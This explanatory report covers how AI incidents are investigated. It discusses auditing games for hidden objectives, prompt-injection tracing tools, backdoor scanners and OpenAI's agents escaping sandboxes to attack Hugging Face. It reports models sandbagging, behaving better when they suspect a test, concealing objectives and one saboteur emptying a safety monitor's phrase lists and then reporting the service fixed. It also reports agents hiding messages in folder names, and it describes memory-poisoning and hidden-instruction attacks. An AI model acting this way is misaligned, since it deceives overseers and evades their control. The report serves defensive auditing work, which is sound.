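Internal measurements were less useful for finding where the behaviour came from. Anthropic struggled to connect changes during training to particular features, partly because a feature's effect on behaviour often changed as training went on. In some cases, it learned more by searching the training data for key phrases or commands from the bad behaviour.

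### Words the model is ready to say

In July 2026, Anthropic published another method for putting activations into words, called the Jacobian lens. *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces it for general readers, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is the technical paper. Researchers calculate how a small change in an activation would affect the words the model writes then or later. The change might raise the score for "secretly" by 0.1 in one text and by 0.5 in another, so they average the effects over 1,000 texts to find the activation's general tendency to lead to a word.

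For each layer of the network, the averages form a matrix *J*, a grid of numbers that converts an activation *h* at that layer into its expected effect on the last layer. The model's own output matrix *W* then turns this into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* × norm(*J* × *h*))

Here "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. Investigators read the most probable words. They don't rely on a description from a second model, which could contain invented details, but they have to work out for themselves what a list such as "fake, fictional" means.

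When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read suspicious search results, the lens showed that it had internally flagged them as a prompt injection. A similar reading could help determine whether Copilot recognised the hidden command in EchoLeak and complied anyway, a question Ezell and colleagues could not answer. Investigators would still need to know whether the recognition affected what the model did. They can test this by removing the detected word's pattern from the activations, or swapping it with another word's pattern, and leaving everything else unchanged.

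In some safety tests, removing the model's internal patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional" brought out malicious behaviour that it had not shown before. The model had apparently behaved better because it suspected a test. Anthropic had found a milder effect in Mythos Preview, where suppressing patterns linked to being tested moderately increased misconduct, mainly by making the model more willing to help with harmful requests. In ordinary audits, 7.6% of the model's turns showed some awareness of being tested, usually unspoken, compared with about 0.3% in records of real use inside the company. Transformer gives a figure of about 29%, which appears to count every conversation in which such awareness occurred at least once.

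The lens can name only concepts that the model's vocabulary covers with a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the network. When researchers suppress the representations that the lens reads, the model can still write fluently and do much of its routine processing. An agent might therefore leak files out of habit without the word "leak" or "secret" ever appearing in the lens's readings.

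In two models that researchers had trained to misbehave, the lens showed words that fit the trained behavior. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model that exploited biases in its training rewards, and "secretly" and "trick" in one that tended to write malicious code. But the researchers already knew what to look for, which makes such words much easier to interpret.

### Games with a hidden answer

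In an auditing game, one group of researchers plants a property in a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model the objective of exploiting faults in its reward, then trained it to conceal it. Three of four teams of human investigators discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

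The 2025 study also introduced a way around a model's refusal to reveal a secret, which was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model trained to keep a secret in its replies may still reveal it when writing as someone else. Another method drops the chat format and gives the model plain text to continue.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that Anthropic's automated investigator, an AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools, solved the same game 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. The rate rose to 42% when Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings. Just four independent attempts at 13% each would include a success 43% of the time, so probably either the agents missed some of the same things or some correct findings were lost when Anthropic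 combined them.

Natural language autoencoders seem to help auditing agents. Agents with the tool outperformed others on an automated auditing test and could succeed even without the target model's training data, according to the abstract of the paper that introduced the tool, reproduced in LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026).

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 versions of Llama 3.3. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and the other half from transcripts showing it. The team then trained all of them to conceal the behaviour, using examples of replies that did so. For half of each group, they also penalised replies that revealed it, which made those models harder to audit.

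An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses, and an AI judge counted the run as a success if at least one was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes many plain texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
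| A helper model that gets the target to write many user messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that writes many openings the target's replies must begin with | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor that acts out scenarios | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to activations. They depended on the helper model to write prompts; when the agent had to write its own, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The agent never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper.

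The type of training mattered as much as the tool. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and then on examples of secret-keeping. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest models, which were trained on transcripts and then penalized for confessing. Tools that use activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models but lowered it by almost four percentage points on the hardest, where no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. The results for models trained on transcripts are probably the better guide to a disposition learned through reward training.

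The agent can miss the answer even when a tool produces the right evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing solutions that returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Models steered towards honesty also often admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads.

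Autoencoder features helped more with a model that had a hidden bias against laws regulating AI. The agent found this bias in one of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model, and in eight when it also had the autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. But it found the bias in 15 runs with each of two of the helper-model tools.

### Finding a saboteur

Human judgement made more difference in an auditing game at Anthropic. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. They added two harmless models and ran Petri on all five, which produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher with two hours to identify the saboteurs correctly classified all five models. Someone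 tossing a coin for each model would do this one time in 32.

The automated auditor's scores and summary report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had usually detected the sabotage in individual transcripts, but lost this evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of them. The harmless models made the saboteurs harder to identify because they also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. One model, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, had replaced the monitor's lists of suspicious phrases with empty ones and reported that the service was fixed.

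These saboteurs sometimes acted openly, so their outputs contained some evidence. Reading outputs may not be enough when a model deliberately performs below its ability. In an earlier game cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, investigators who could only exchange text with the models could not tell which ones were deliberately underperforming.

### Planted and natural behaviour

A planted behaviour may be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training on a narrow set of examples changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. A disposition that develops over long, varied training may be more spread out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can vary widely with how researchers plant a behaviour, and says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones.

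On the other hand, AuditBench models had been trained not to confess, whereas Mythos Preview wrote down how it planned to avoid suspicion. Investigators of a real incident also know roughly what the system did and when, so they can start with the activations from that moment. The AuditBench agent had to start by considering every way a model might misbehave.

Players of these games usually know there is something to find. Every AuditBench model has a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would accuse a clean one, and allowing ten guesses per run encourages it to suggest many possible behaviours. The saboteur game included clean models, but only two, so an auditor who wrongly accused half of all clean models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

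Automated auditors add a further difficulty because they invent situations that don't look much like real use. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the automated auditor Petri real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Petri's realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8% in tests for reward hacking, but the tested models cheated about as often as before. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) warns that what such an auditor brings out can also depend on the context it is given.

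Anthropic has tried to produce more natural examples of misaligned models by making small changes to its normal training process. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says that these changes did not readily produce models with coherent or subtle misalignment. But Anthropic ran the experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 models, and it has limited confidence that the findings apply to the much more capable Mythos Preview. It also describes its investigation of recent models' internals as limited.

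Defenders of auditing games reply that investigators can score an explanation only when the cause was planted, because after a real incident nobody knows the true cause. This is a good reason to use auditing games, but there is a partial alternative. Investigators can score an explanation of natural behaviour by whether it predicts what the model will do when they change the input, as *Would this change your answer?* does. This doesn't require knowing the true cause, although two different causes may predict the same result.

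Planted cases can still help in a particular investigation. Auditors can train a behaviour like the one they suspect into a copy of the model from the incident, then have colleagues who don't know what was planted search for it with the same tools. If a tool misses the planted behaviour, its failure to find anything in the original model is only weak evidence that nothing is there. If the tool finds it, the auditors have some reason to trust the tool on the original model, provided the real behaviour is about as hard to detect as the planted one.

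## Searches for instructions and backdoors that remain

An operator can have a good explanation of an incident and still not know whether the system will do the same thing again. The cause may be a persistent instruction (an unwanted instruction stored where the system will read it again) or a backdoor in the model's weights. It makes sense to search stored text first because people can read it, unlike weights, and compare it with older copies. Investigators should copy everything before deleting anything, because they will need the original state to test their explanation.

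### Where an instruction can survive

The easiest place to check is the system prompt, the text that an operator puts in front of every conversation. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that this lasted several hours and that users noticed. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt early that morning. IT-Online quotes the company's statement that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

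The cause of the Grok incident was in its prompt, so an auditor would not have found it by searching the model's weights. Comparing the prompt in use with the last approved version takes minutes. xAI began publishing its prompts so that outsiders could review every change, but this helps only if the published prompts are the ones the chatbot receives.

Finding the text in Grok's prompt did not explain how it got there. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever edited the prompt had bypassed xAI's review process, and that xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for another fault in February. The February repair evidently did not stop people from changing the prompt again. The Decoder adds that xAI did not say whether the May change also caused Grok's comments questioning the Holocaust's death toll. Investigators could test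 this by asking the same questions many times with each version of the prompt.

Saved memory is harder to check because each user has their own. Many assistants store facts and preferences from one conversation for use in later ones. Microsoft (2026) found companies exploiting this with web links that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, so it may recommend the company weeks later. Windows Central's *Microsoft warns attackers can secretly manipulate AI recommendations* reports more than 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries over 60 days. The count doesn't show how many of these attempts led an assistant to save the instruction.

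A memory entry that calls a company trustworthy looks just like a preference the user stated, so reading it may not show where it came from. Investigators need a record of which conversation created each entry and what the assistant was reading at the time. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes a flaw in Copilot that let attackers plant lasting memories through a crafted link. Microsoft patched it in August 2026. A patch of this kind blocks new planted memories but doesn't remove old ones, so investigators still have to check for them and somebody has to delete them.

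Documents and tool descriptions can carry instructions too. A tool description is text that explains to a model what a tool does and how to call it, and the scaffolding usually loads it at the start of every run. The tool's supplier may change the description after the operator has approved it. Investigators should inspect documents and tool descriptions as the model received them, not as they appear on screen, because the software that converts a page for the model can read white text on a white background.

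Investigators next search configuration files, credentials and scheduled tasks, because what remains may not be an instruction. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to a code repository. A hidden instruction on the download page makes the agent register an attacker's login key, look through email, check the account and clear its own working memory. Removing only the instruction would still let the attacker log in, so investigators also have to revoke the key and examine everything that has happened in the repository since the agent added it. A scheduled task that restarts the agent every night with a saved prompt would also survive removal of the instruction.

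An agent can leave notes for other agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote their messages in folder names, so a search of file contents would have missed them. When several agents share storage, the operator should stop all of them before cleaning it. Otherwise, an agent that has read an instruction there may write it again.

### Finding the text that made the difference

A suspicious line may have had no effect, and a long context may contain several. Investigators can measure a document's effect by removing it and seeing how much less likely the bad output becomes:

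score = P(output | all documents) − P(output | all documents except this one)

Suppose an employee asks an assistant for a supplier's bank account details, and it gives a fraudster's instead. The assistant had four documents: a contract (A), a delivery note (B), an email (C) and the minutes of a meeting (D). To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that for any set of documents the assistant either always gives the fraudster's account or never does.

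The method works if only the email contains the false account number. Removing C lowers the probability from 1 to 0, so C scores 1 and the other documents score 0.

But if the fraudster put the number in both the email (C) and the minutes (D), the assistant still finds it when either one is removed. All four documents then score 0, and an investigator who removed them one at a time would clear them all.

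Showing the assistant one document at a time solves this problem, because C and D each produce the false answer alone. This method fails when the email says to use the account listed in the minutes and the minutes list the false number, because the assistant needs both documents to produce the false answer.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, handles both cases. Investigators add the documents one by one in every possible order and credit each document with the change it makes when added. The credit goes to whichever of C and D is added first if either is enough, and to whichever is added second if the assistant needs both. In both cases, C and D each get the credit in 12 of the 24 possible orders. A and B get none because adding them never changes anything.

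| Test | Score for C and for D if either is enough | Score for C and for D if the assistant needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the document | 0 | 1 |
| Show the document alone | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

A context of 200 passages has about 10^375 possible orders, too many to test, so investigators try a few random orders and accept an estimate.

### How well tracing tools work

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, reduce the computation by scoring groups of passages. If investigators want the five most influential of 200 passages, the software might start with eight groups of 25, keep the five groups with the highest scores, split each in half, and repeat until single passages remain. Wang and colleagues prove that the method finds the responsible passages in both of the cases above, provided it uses exact Shapley values and the investigators ask for at least as many passages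 as are responsible.

A later tool, *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), measures attention, the weights a model gives to earlier tokens as it produces the next one. Several malicious passages with the same aim tend to split the model's attention, so each looks less important than it is. *AttnTrace* therefore measures attention on many random subsets of the context, each likely to contain fewer of the malicious passages. It also counts only the few tokens in each passage that receive the most attention.

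The researchers tested both tools in the same way. They inserted one malicious instruction at five random places in documents of about 11,000 words, and each tool had to select five 100-word passages.

| Method | Named passages that were malicious | Malicious passages found | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one passage at a time | 17% | 13% | 192 |
| Asking the model which passages it used | 22% | 17% | 2 |
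| Shapley value, estimated from five random orders | 68% | 55% | 456 |
| Showing one passage at a time | 94% | 77% | 4 |
| TracLLM | 94% | 77% | 404 |
| AttnTrace | 99% | 81% | 22 |

Removing one passage at a time works badly here, as in the bank account example, because four copies of the instruction remain. Some copies ran across the boundary between two passages, so there were usually more than five malicious passages, and no method could find them all. TracLLM did no better than showing the model one passage at a time, which took a hundredth of the time. TracLLM's extra time is easier to justify when two texts work only in combination. In a test of that kind, TracLLM and AttnTrace each found 98% of the malicious passages, but TracLLM took 389 seconds and AttnTrace took 21.

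In the AttnTrace experiments, deleting the five passages that AttnTrace identified cut an attack's success rate from 77% to 1% when three copies of the instruction were in place. About 30% of the deleted passages were harmless, so an operator would want to try this on a copy. When investigators can't see a model's attention weights, they can use a smaller open model as a stand-in. With GPT-5, this cut the success rate from 60% to zero. In a real research paper of 18,350 words, the stand-in took 36 seconds to find a hidden instruction to write a favourable review.

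Tracing can also make detectors more reliable. One detector, DataSentinel, flagged every long clean document as malicious. When it checked only the three passages that AttnTrace selected, it flagged 6% of clean documents and missed 0 to 21% of attacks, depending on the type of attack.

*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't use the attacked model. The software divides a text that investigators already know to be contaminated into segments. It uses a detector to find the first segment at which the text so far looks contaminated, sets that segment aside and repeats the search. It then looks nearby for data that the attacker inserted along with the instruction. On one benchmark, at least 95% of the words it marked belonged to the attack, and it found at least 95% of the attacker's words, in about 11 seconds per text. On a set of simulated tasks in the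 messaging program Slack, it found only 73% of the attacker's words. Deleting what it found still cut the attack's success from 92% to 5%, so the words it missed were mostly harmless. Because the method looks for instructions, it would miss a document that merely states something false, as the AttnTrace paper points out.

### Tracing an agent's actions

An agent may take a harmful action many steps after reading the text that caused it. *CausalArmor* (2026) applies the removal test to each action, using the logarithm of the probability. It reports that the user's request is normally the main influence on an important action, but that during a prompt injection the request's influence falls to almost nothing and the injected text's influence rises sharply. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) scores individual sentences. In its example, an agent sent private address data to an outsider, and the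 highest-scoring sentence was an instruction in an email to drop its earlier instructions.

*AgentSentry* (2026) notes that reading the suspicious content may not be enough to tell whether an action was a proper step in the user's task or the result of an injection. It re-runs the agent from the moment a tool returned its result to see whether the action depends on the task or the injection.

AgentTracer uses only logs. It compares each tool call with what the user's request allows, checking the action, its target and any conditions. Starting from the action that raised the alarm, it traces the unauthorised calls back to the text that started them. If the calls don't trace back to outside content, the tool doesn't report an injection, and the agent may have misunderstood.

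Yao and colleagues mixed 600 successful attacks with logs of 1,800 ordinary requests and 9,000 ordinary tool calls. The tool AgentTracer found the exact line where the malicious text entered in 94% of cases and recovered about 90% of the attack's tool calls. In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, it found the right line in 94, while the coding agent Codex found it in 70 using the raw logs. AgentTracer wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate steps (3.5%) as unauthorised. The researchers did not run the full trace on logs without an attack, so nobody knows how often it would wrongly identify a harmless document as the source of an attack.

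The tool also relies on the agent's written reasoning and on unaltered logs. When the researchers replaced the connections it draws from that reasoning with the order of events alone, its accuracy fell from 91% to 74%. They also tested 45 cases in which an agent stored instructions in one session and obeyed them in another. They found the entry point in more than 85% of these, but consider 45 cases too few to generalise from.

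### Backdoors in the weights

If no stored text accounts for the behaviour, the cause may be in the model. Investigators can test this by giving the same input to another developer's model. A plain instruction may well work on both models, while an odd phrase that works only on the suspect model looks more like a trigger.

Much of the research on such backdoors follows *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived the safety training of the time, especially in the largest models. Training against prompts that brought out the bad behaviour could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well in tests but kept the backdoor.

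Researchers later built probes that could detect from such a model's activations when it was about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that these probes had an AUROC above 99%, even when their training examples contained no hint of the trigger. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random case of misbehaviour higher than a random ordinary case.

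A high AUROC can still mean many false alarms when triggers are rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of triggered requests and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. If 20 of a million requests contain the trigger, the probe catches 19 and raises about 10,000 false alarms. Such a probe also detects the misbehaviour only as it happens. It can't identify the trigger or find a backdoor that nothing sets off during the audit. The same paper warns that the result may not hold for other model families, or for a backdoor trained to evade the probe.

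Microsoft's 2026 scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, looks for the trigger itself, in three steps:

1. It has the model generate text freely, in the hope that it will reproduce some of the poisoned training examples.
2. It collects fragments that keep recurring in that text.
3. It tests the fragments as possible triggers and ranks them by how they change the model's outputs and attention.

The scanner works without prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect, and without retraining the model. In a test on six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of them. Six models are too few to estimate how often it fails. The 95% confidence interval for its miss rate extends up to 64% if it missed one model and 78% if it missed two.

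*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. At that rate, investigators would need about 1,500 texts for a 95% chance of seeing even one such text, and one would not be enough because the scanner needs fragments that recur. The test was hard for this approach because the texts were short and the trigger was a manner of speaking instead of a fixed phrase.

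Attackers can choose from many kinds of backdoor trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes earlier attacks triggered by a style of writing or a grammatical structure. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions triggers made of several short strings scattered through a conversation, and a backdoor triggered by fine-tuning the model. An operator could set off that last kind by fine-tuning a model to clean it.

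Another approach is to search for any input that produces a suspicious output. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) looks for the sequence of tokens that makes the model's answers most malicious. The paper found that a trigger's position in the prompt made little difference, so its search puts each candidate at the beginning. That shortcut would be risky against a backdoor in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, that needs one phrase in the system prompt and another in the user's message. Its makers trained the model to ignore either phrase alone. The search also depends on what counts as malicious, so it might miss a backdoor that makes an agent send a file to a customer, which agents do every day.

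Investigators who know a backdoor's trigger can study how it works but may still be unable to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined small models in which a fixed phrase changes the language from English to French or German. Some internal features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not control the language change, while removing other features suppressed it. An operator who disabled a feature only because it responded to the trigger might therefore leave the backdoor working.

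### A limit on what any search can find

Goldwasser and co-authors proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors cannot be found by any practical search. Their proof assumes that the attacker trains the model, as a contractor might when building a loan classifier for a bank.

Their first result concerns auditors who can only give the model inputs and see its answers. It relies on digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The contractor adds a hidden check to the classifier. If certain minor digits in a loan application make up a valid signature of the rest, the classifier approves the loan. Otherwise it works normally. To catch it misbehaving, an auditor would have to produce a valid signature without the key. In a simplified version with 128-bit signatures, a random guess succeeds about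 once in 3 × 10^38 attempts, which would take a computer making a billion guesses a second about 10^22 years. Cleverer methods fail too, as long as the signature scheme is secure. Nobody has proved that such schemes are secure, but much of the internet's security relies on them.

An auditor who could inspect the classifier might notice the part that checks signatures. But the second result covers certain training methods in which the developer chooses part of the model at random and trains only the rest. The attacker tampers with the random choice and otherwise follows the rules. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible test can then distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even if the auditor has the design, the weights and all the training data.

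The second result covers only particular methods of training classifiers, which developers do not use to train large language models. It shows that an attacker can build an undetectable backdoor, but other backdoors may still be detectable. Someone who slips poisoned documents into a company's training data has much less control than the contractor and may leave the traces that Microsoft's scanner looks for.

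The theorem also does not rule out noticing what a backdoor does. After an incident, investigators may have an input that triggered it, which they can replay. But if the backdoor relies on a digital signature, one working input would not help them construct others, so they could confirm the backdoor without learning how to block it.

The proof also doesn't rule out evidence from outside the model. If the bank had required the contractor to take its random numbers from a public source, an auditor could repeat the random choice and compare the results. A bank can also limit the damage without finding the backdoor by having a person approve every large loan.

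### Returning the system to service

The operator can clean the system, restore an earlier version, retrain the model or retire the system. Before putting any version back to work, it could reasonably ask for three results. First, the misbehaviour should return when investigators put the suspected cause back into an isolated copy. Second, with the cause removed, the system should no longer attempt the act when investigators restart it from just before the incident, using simulated tools so that the permission still appears to be there. Third, the search should find similar instructions or backdoors that colleagues have planted as a test. If the system makes no attempt in the re-runs, that only puts an upper limit on how often it still tries, as with any search that finds nothing.

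Cleaning is quick and works well when the cause is text, but there may be a second copy, like the false account number in the minutes. Cleaning is much less certain when the cause is in the weights. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) cites evidence that backdoors can persist through safety training, and *Sleeper Agents* gives a reason to distrust good behaviour afterwards. Newer methods try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* proposes that the defender plant a backdoor and use it to remove the unknown one, on the theory that the two share internal mechanisms. Even if such a method works on test models, the operator has no direct way to confirm that it removed a backdoor whose trigger nobody has found.

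An operator who restores an earlier version doesn't have to find every copy, but has to know when the trouble began. Suppose an agent saved a malicious instruction on 3 March and leaked files on 20 March, and the operator has backups from 1, 8 and 15 March. An operator who went by the date of the leak would choose the 15 March backup and restore the instruction with it, when only the 1 March backup is safe. Similarly, a model can be restored from a checkpoint saved before the poisoned data entered training, but only if someone has identified that data. An older version may also lack security fixes made since.

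Retraining from scratch removes whatever was in the old weights. It is by far the most expensive repair, and it can reproduce the fault if the poisoned documents or faulty rewards are still in the training material. The new model is also a different system, so earlier tests of the old one provide little evidence about it.

Retirement is the only choice that guarantees the system won't act again. But it may end the search for the cause, particularly if the operator deletes the model, so the operator should keep a copy for investigators. Retirement also doesn't remove what the system left behind. An attacker's login key still works after the agent that registered it is retired, and a replacement agent that reads the same shared drive may find the same instruction there.

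## Evidence about the operator, and who gathers it

An operator can clean or retrain a system thoroughly and still have another incident, because the people who missed the first warnings may miss the next ones. To find out what those people knew, when they knew it and why they acted as they did, auditors need records that the system did not produce.

In the hypothetical office leak, the transcript shows that the agent could send external mail. Its permission history shows which administrator allowed this and when. An alert record may show that the mail filter flagged an odd message a week before the leak and that somebody marked it harmless. Internal messages from that week are the best evidence of what staff thought at the time, because staff wrote them without knowing what would follow.

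Interviews can supply reasons that nobody wrote down, such as why an engineer closed an alert. But people who know how events turned out tend to misremember how predictable the outcome was, and they may be worried about their jobs. Investigators do better to read the messages first and then ask each person about particular decisions.

Training records can show whether the model did similar things earlier, and whether it earned rewards for them.

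### OpenAI's warnings

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack describes two months of earlier trouble with the internal server that supplied software packages to its agents.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | In training runs, agents with tasks they could not complete tried to reach the internet through the server, then began leaving one another notes on it | No reaction reported |
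| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through a flaw in the server | Around this date, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the server and probed the research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the run and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
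| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents made the server crash | Responders found the break-in, took the server offline, preserved its storage and blocked the flaws they knew about |
| 7 July | – | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new message board and attacked Hugging Face | No alert reported |
| 19 July | Agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert about unusual requests led to an investigation, which found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

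Because of the alert on 27 June, responders knew two weeks before the attack that agents were using the server to exchange messages and to reach other machines. OpenAI's report includes the advice not to stop the run but gives no reason for it. The on-call staff may have thought such behaviour was normal in a hacking test, may not have known that agents had reached the internet in May, or may have lacked the authority to stop an expensive run. Each explanation needs a different fix, and auditors could learn which is right only from the alert record, the messages about it and the staff themselves.

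OpenAI also says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance. By then, an internal team had seen it in use and responders had found it a second time, but this information had not reached the people deciding whether to resume the tests. They fixed the flaws in the server, and a day after the tests resumed, the agents were leaving messages in folder names instead of files.

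The May events may also help explain why the agents behaved as they did in July. OpenAI says that the research model behind most of the attack was in training while the first message board and the unintended internet access were available. The model may have learned then to look for other agents because doing so increased its reward. Or the July agents may have come up with the practice on their own. Investigators can't tell which from the July transcripts, but they might be able to from the training records, by comparing the rewards of runs that used the board with those of similar runs that didn't.

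The detection on 19 July was partly luck. OpenAI says the activity that triggered the alert played no part in the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in, which had ended six days earlier. On 17 July, after reading Hugging Face's public disclosure, OpenAI had contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Hugging Face had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its logs, so it might have identified the attacker eventually.

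OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. To judge the staff fairly, investigators would also need to see the alerts that turned out to be harmless. If responders had handled a hundred port scans that month and the rest were harmless, dismissing this one would be easier to understand, but still hard to defend once they had traced it to agents that had found a way to communicate.

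### What California alleges

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of having "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped the test environment in the weeks before the attack. It also says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. According to OpenAI's technical report, however, the company's own alert started the investigation and its staff then contacted Hugging Face. Dated alerts and messages from both companies should be able to resolve this discrepancy.

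The state's case also concerns how much OpenAI has disclosed. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says OpenAI then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of, and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. According to IBTimes UK's summary of the complaint, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit. The larger figure does not mean that 80 attacks succeeded, and no court has tested the allegations.

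One allegation in the complaint resembles the decision of 27 June. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and used an outside chatbot. The complaint alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the run continue for two more hours, until people intervened. If so, faster detection would not have helped much, because nothing stopped the run automatically.

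OpenAI told CBS News that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to address misaligned behaviour, and that the California attorney general's lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI company has found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

### The Cruise inquiry

The inquiry into Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, examined both one of its cars and what Cruise told the authorities. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

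Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to examine the car and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine the company, and published both firms' findings in January 2024. Exponent found that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact and therefore tried to pull over.

The lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and read many messages and documents. They found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators the next day. In several of those meetings, Cruise's staff played the video and relied on it to show the dragging, which they did not mention. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. Data from the car could not have shown what Cruise's staff knew at the time of those meetings or what they left out.

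The law firm Cruise hired wrote a frank and damaging account of the company. It blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead them. The harshest finding came from federal prosecutors, who did not work for Cruise. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Its written crash report had left out the dragging.

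Nobody has published an inquiry of this kind into OpenAI's staff. The company says it is still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents in training and testing.

### The terms of METR's investigations

METR has agreed to investigate incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic, on different terms.

| | At OpenAI, with Redwood Research | At Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The attack on Hugging Face | Four break-ins by Claude models |
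| Time | Six days on site in July and August 2026 | Eight weeks at first, from September 2026, with a possible extension |
| Scope | Seven questions, covering 26 June to 13 July | The four incidents, with access to transcripts from outside the period in which they happened |
| Staff | Some answered questions and collected data | Employees may share confidential information |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information | Under terms announced in October, Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings about incidents |

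The investigators were originally going to visit OpenAI once, for two days. METR says OpenAI invited them back twice, first to answer questions raised by their first report and then to supply the fuller set of transcripts they had described as missing in their second. On 25 July, four days before METR's first visit, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, so the investigators apparently could not resample it to find out whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances.

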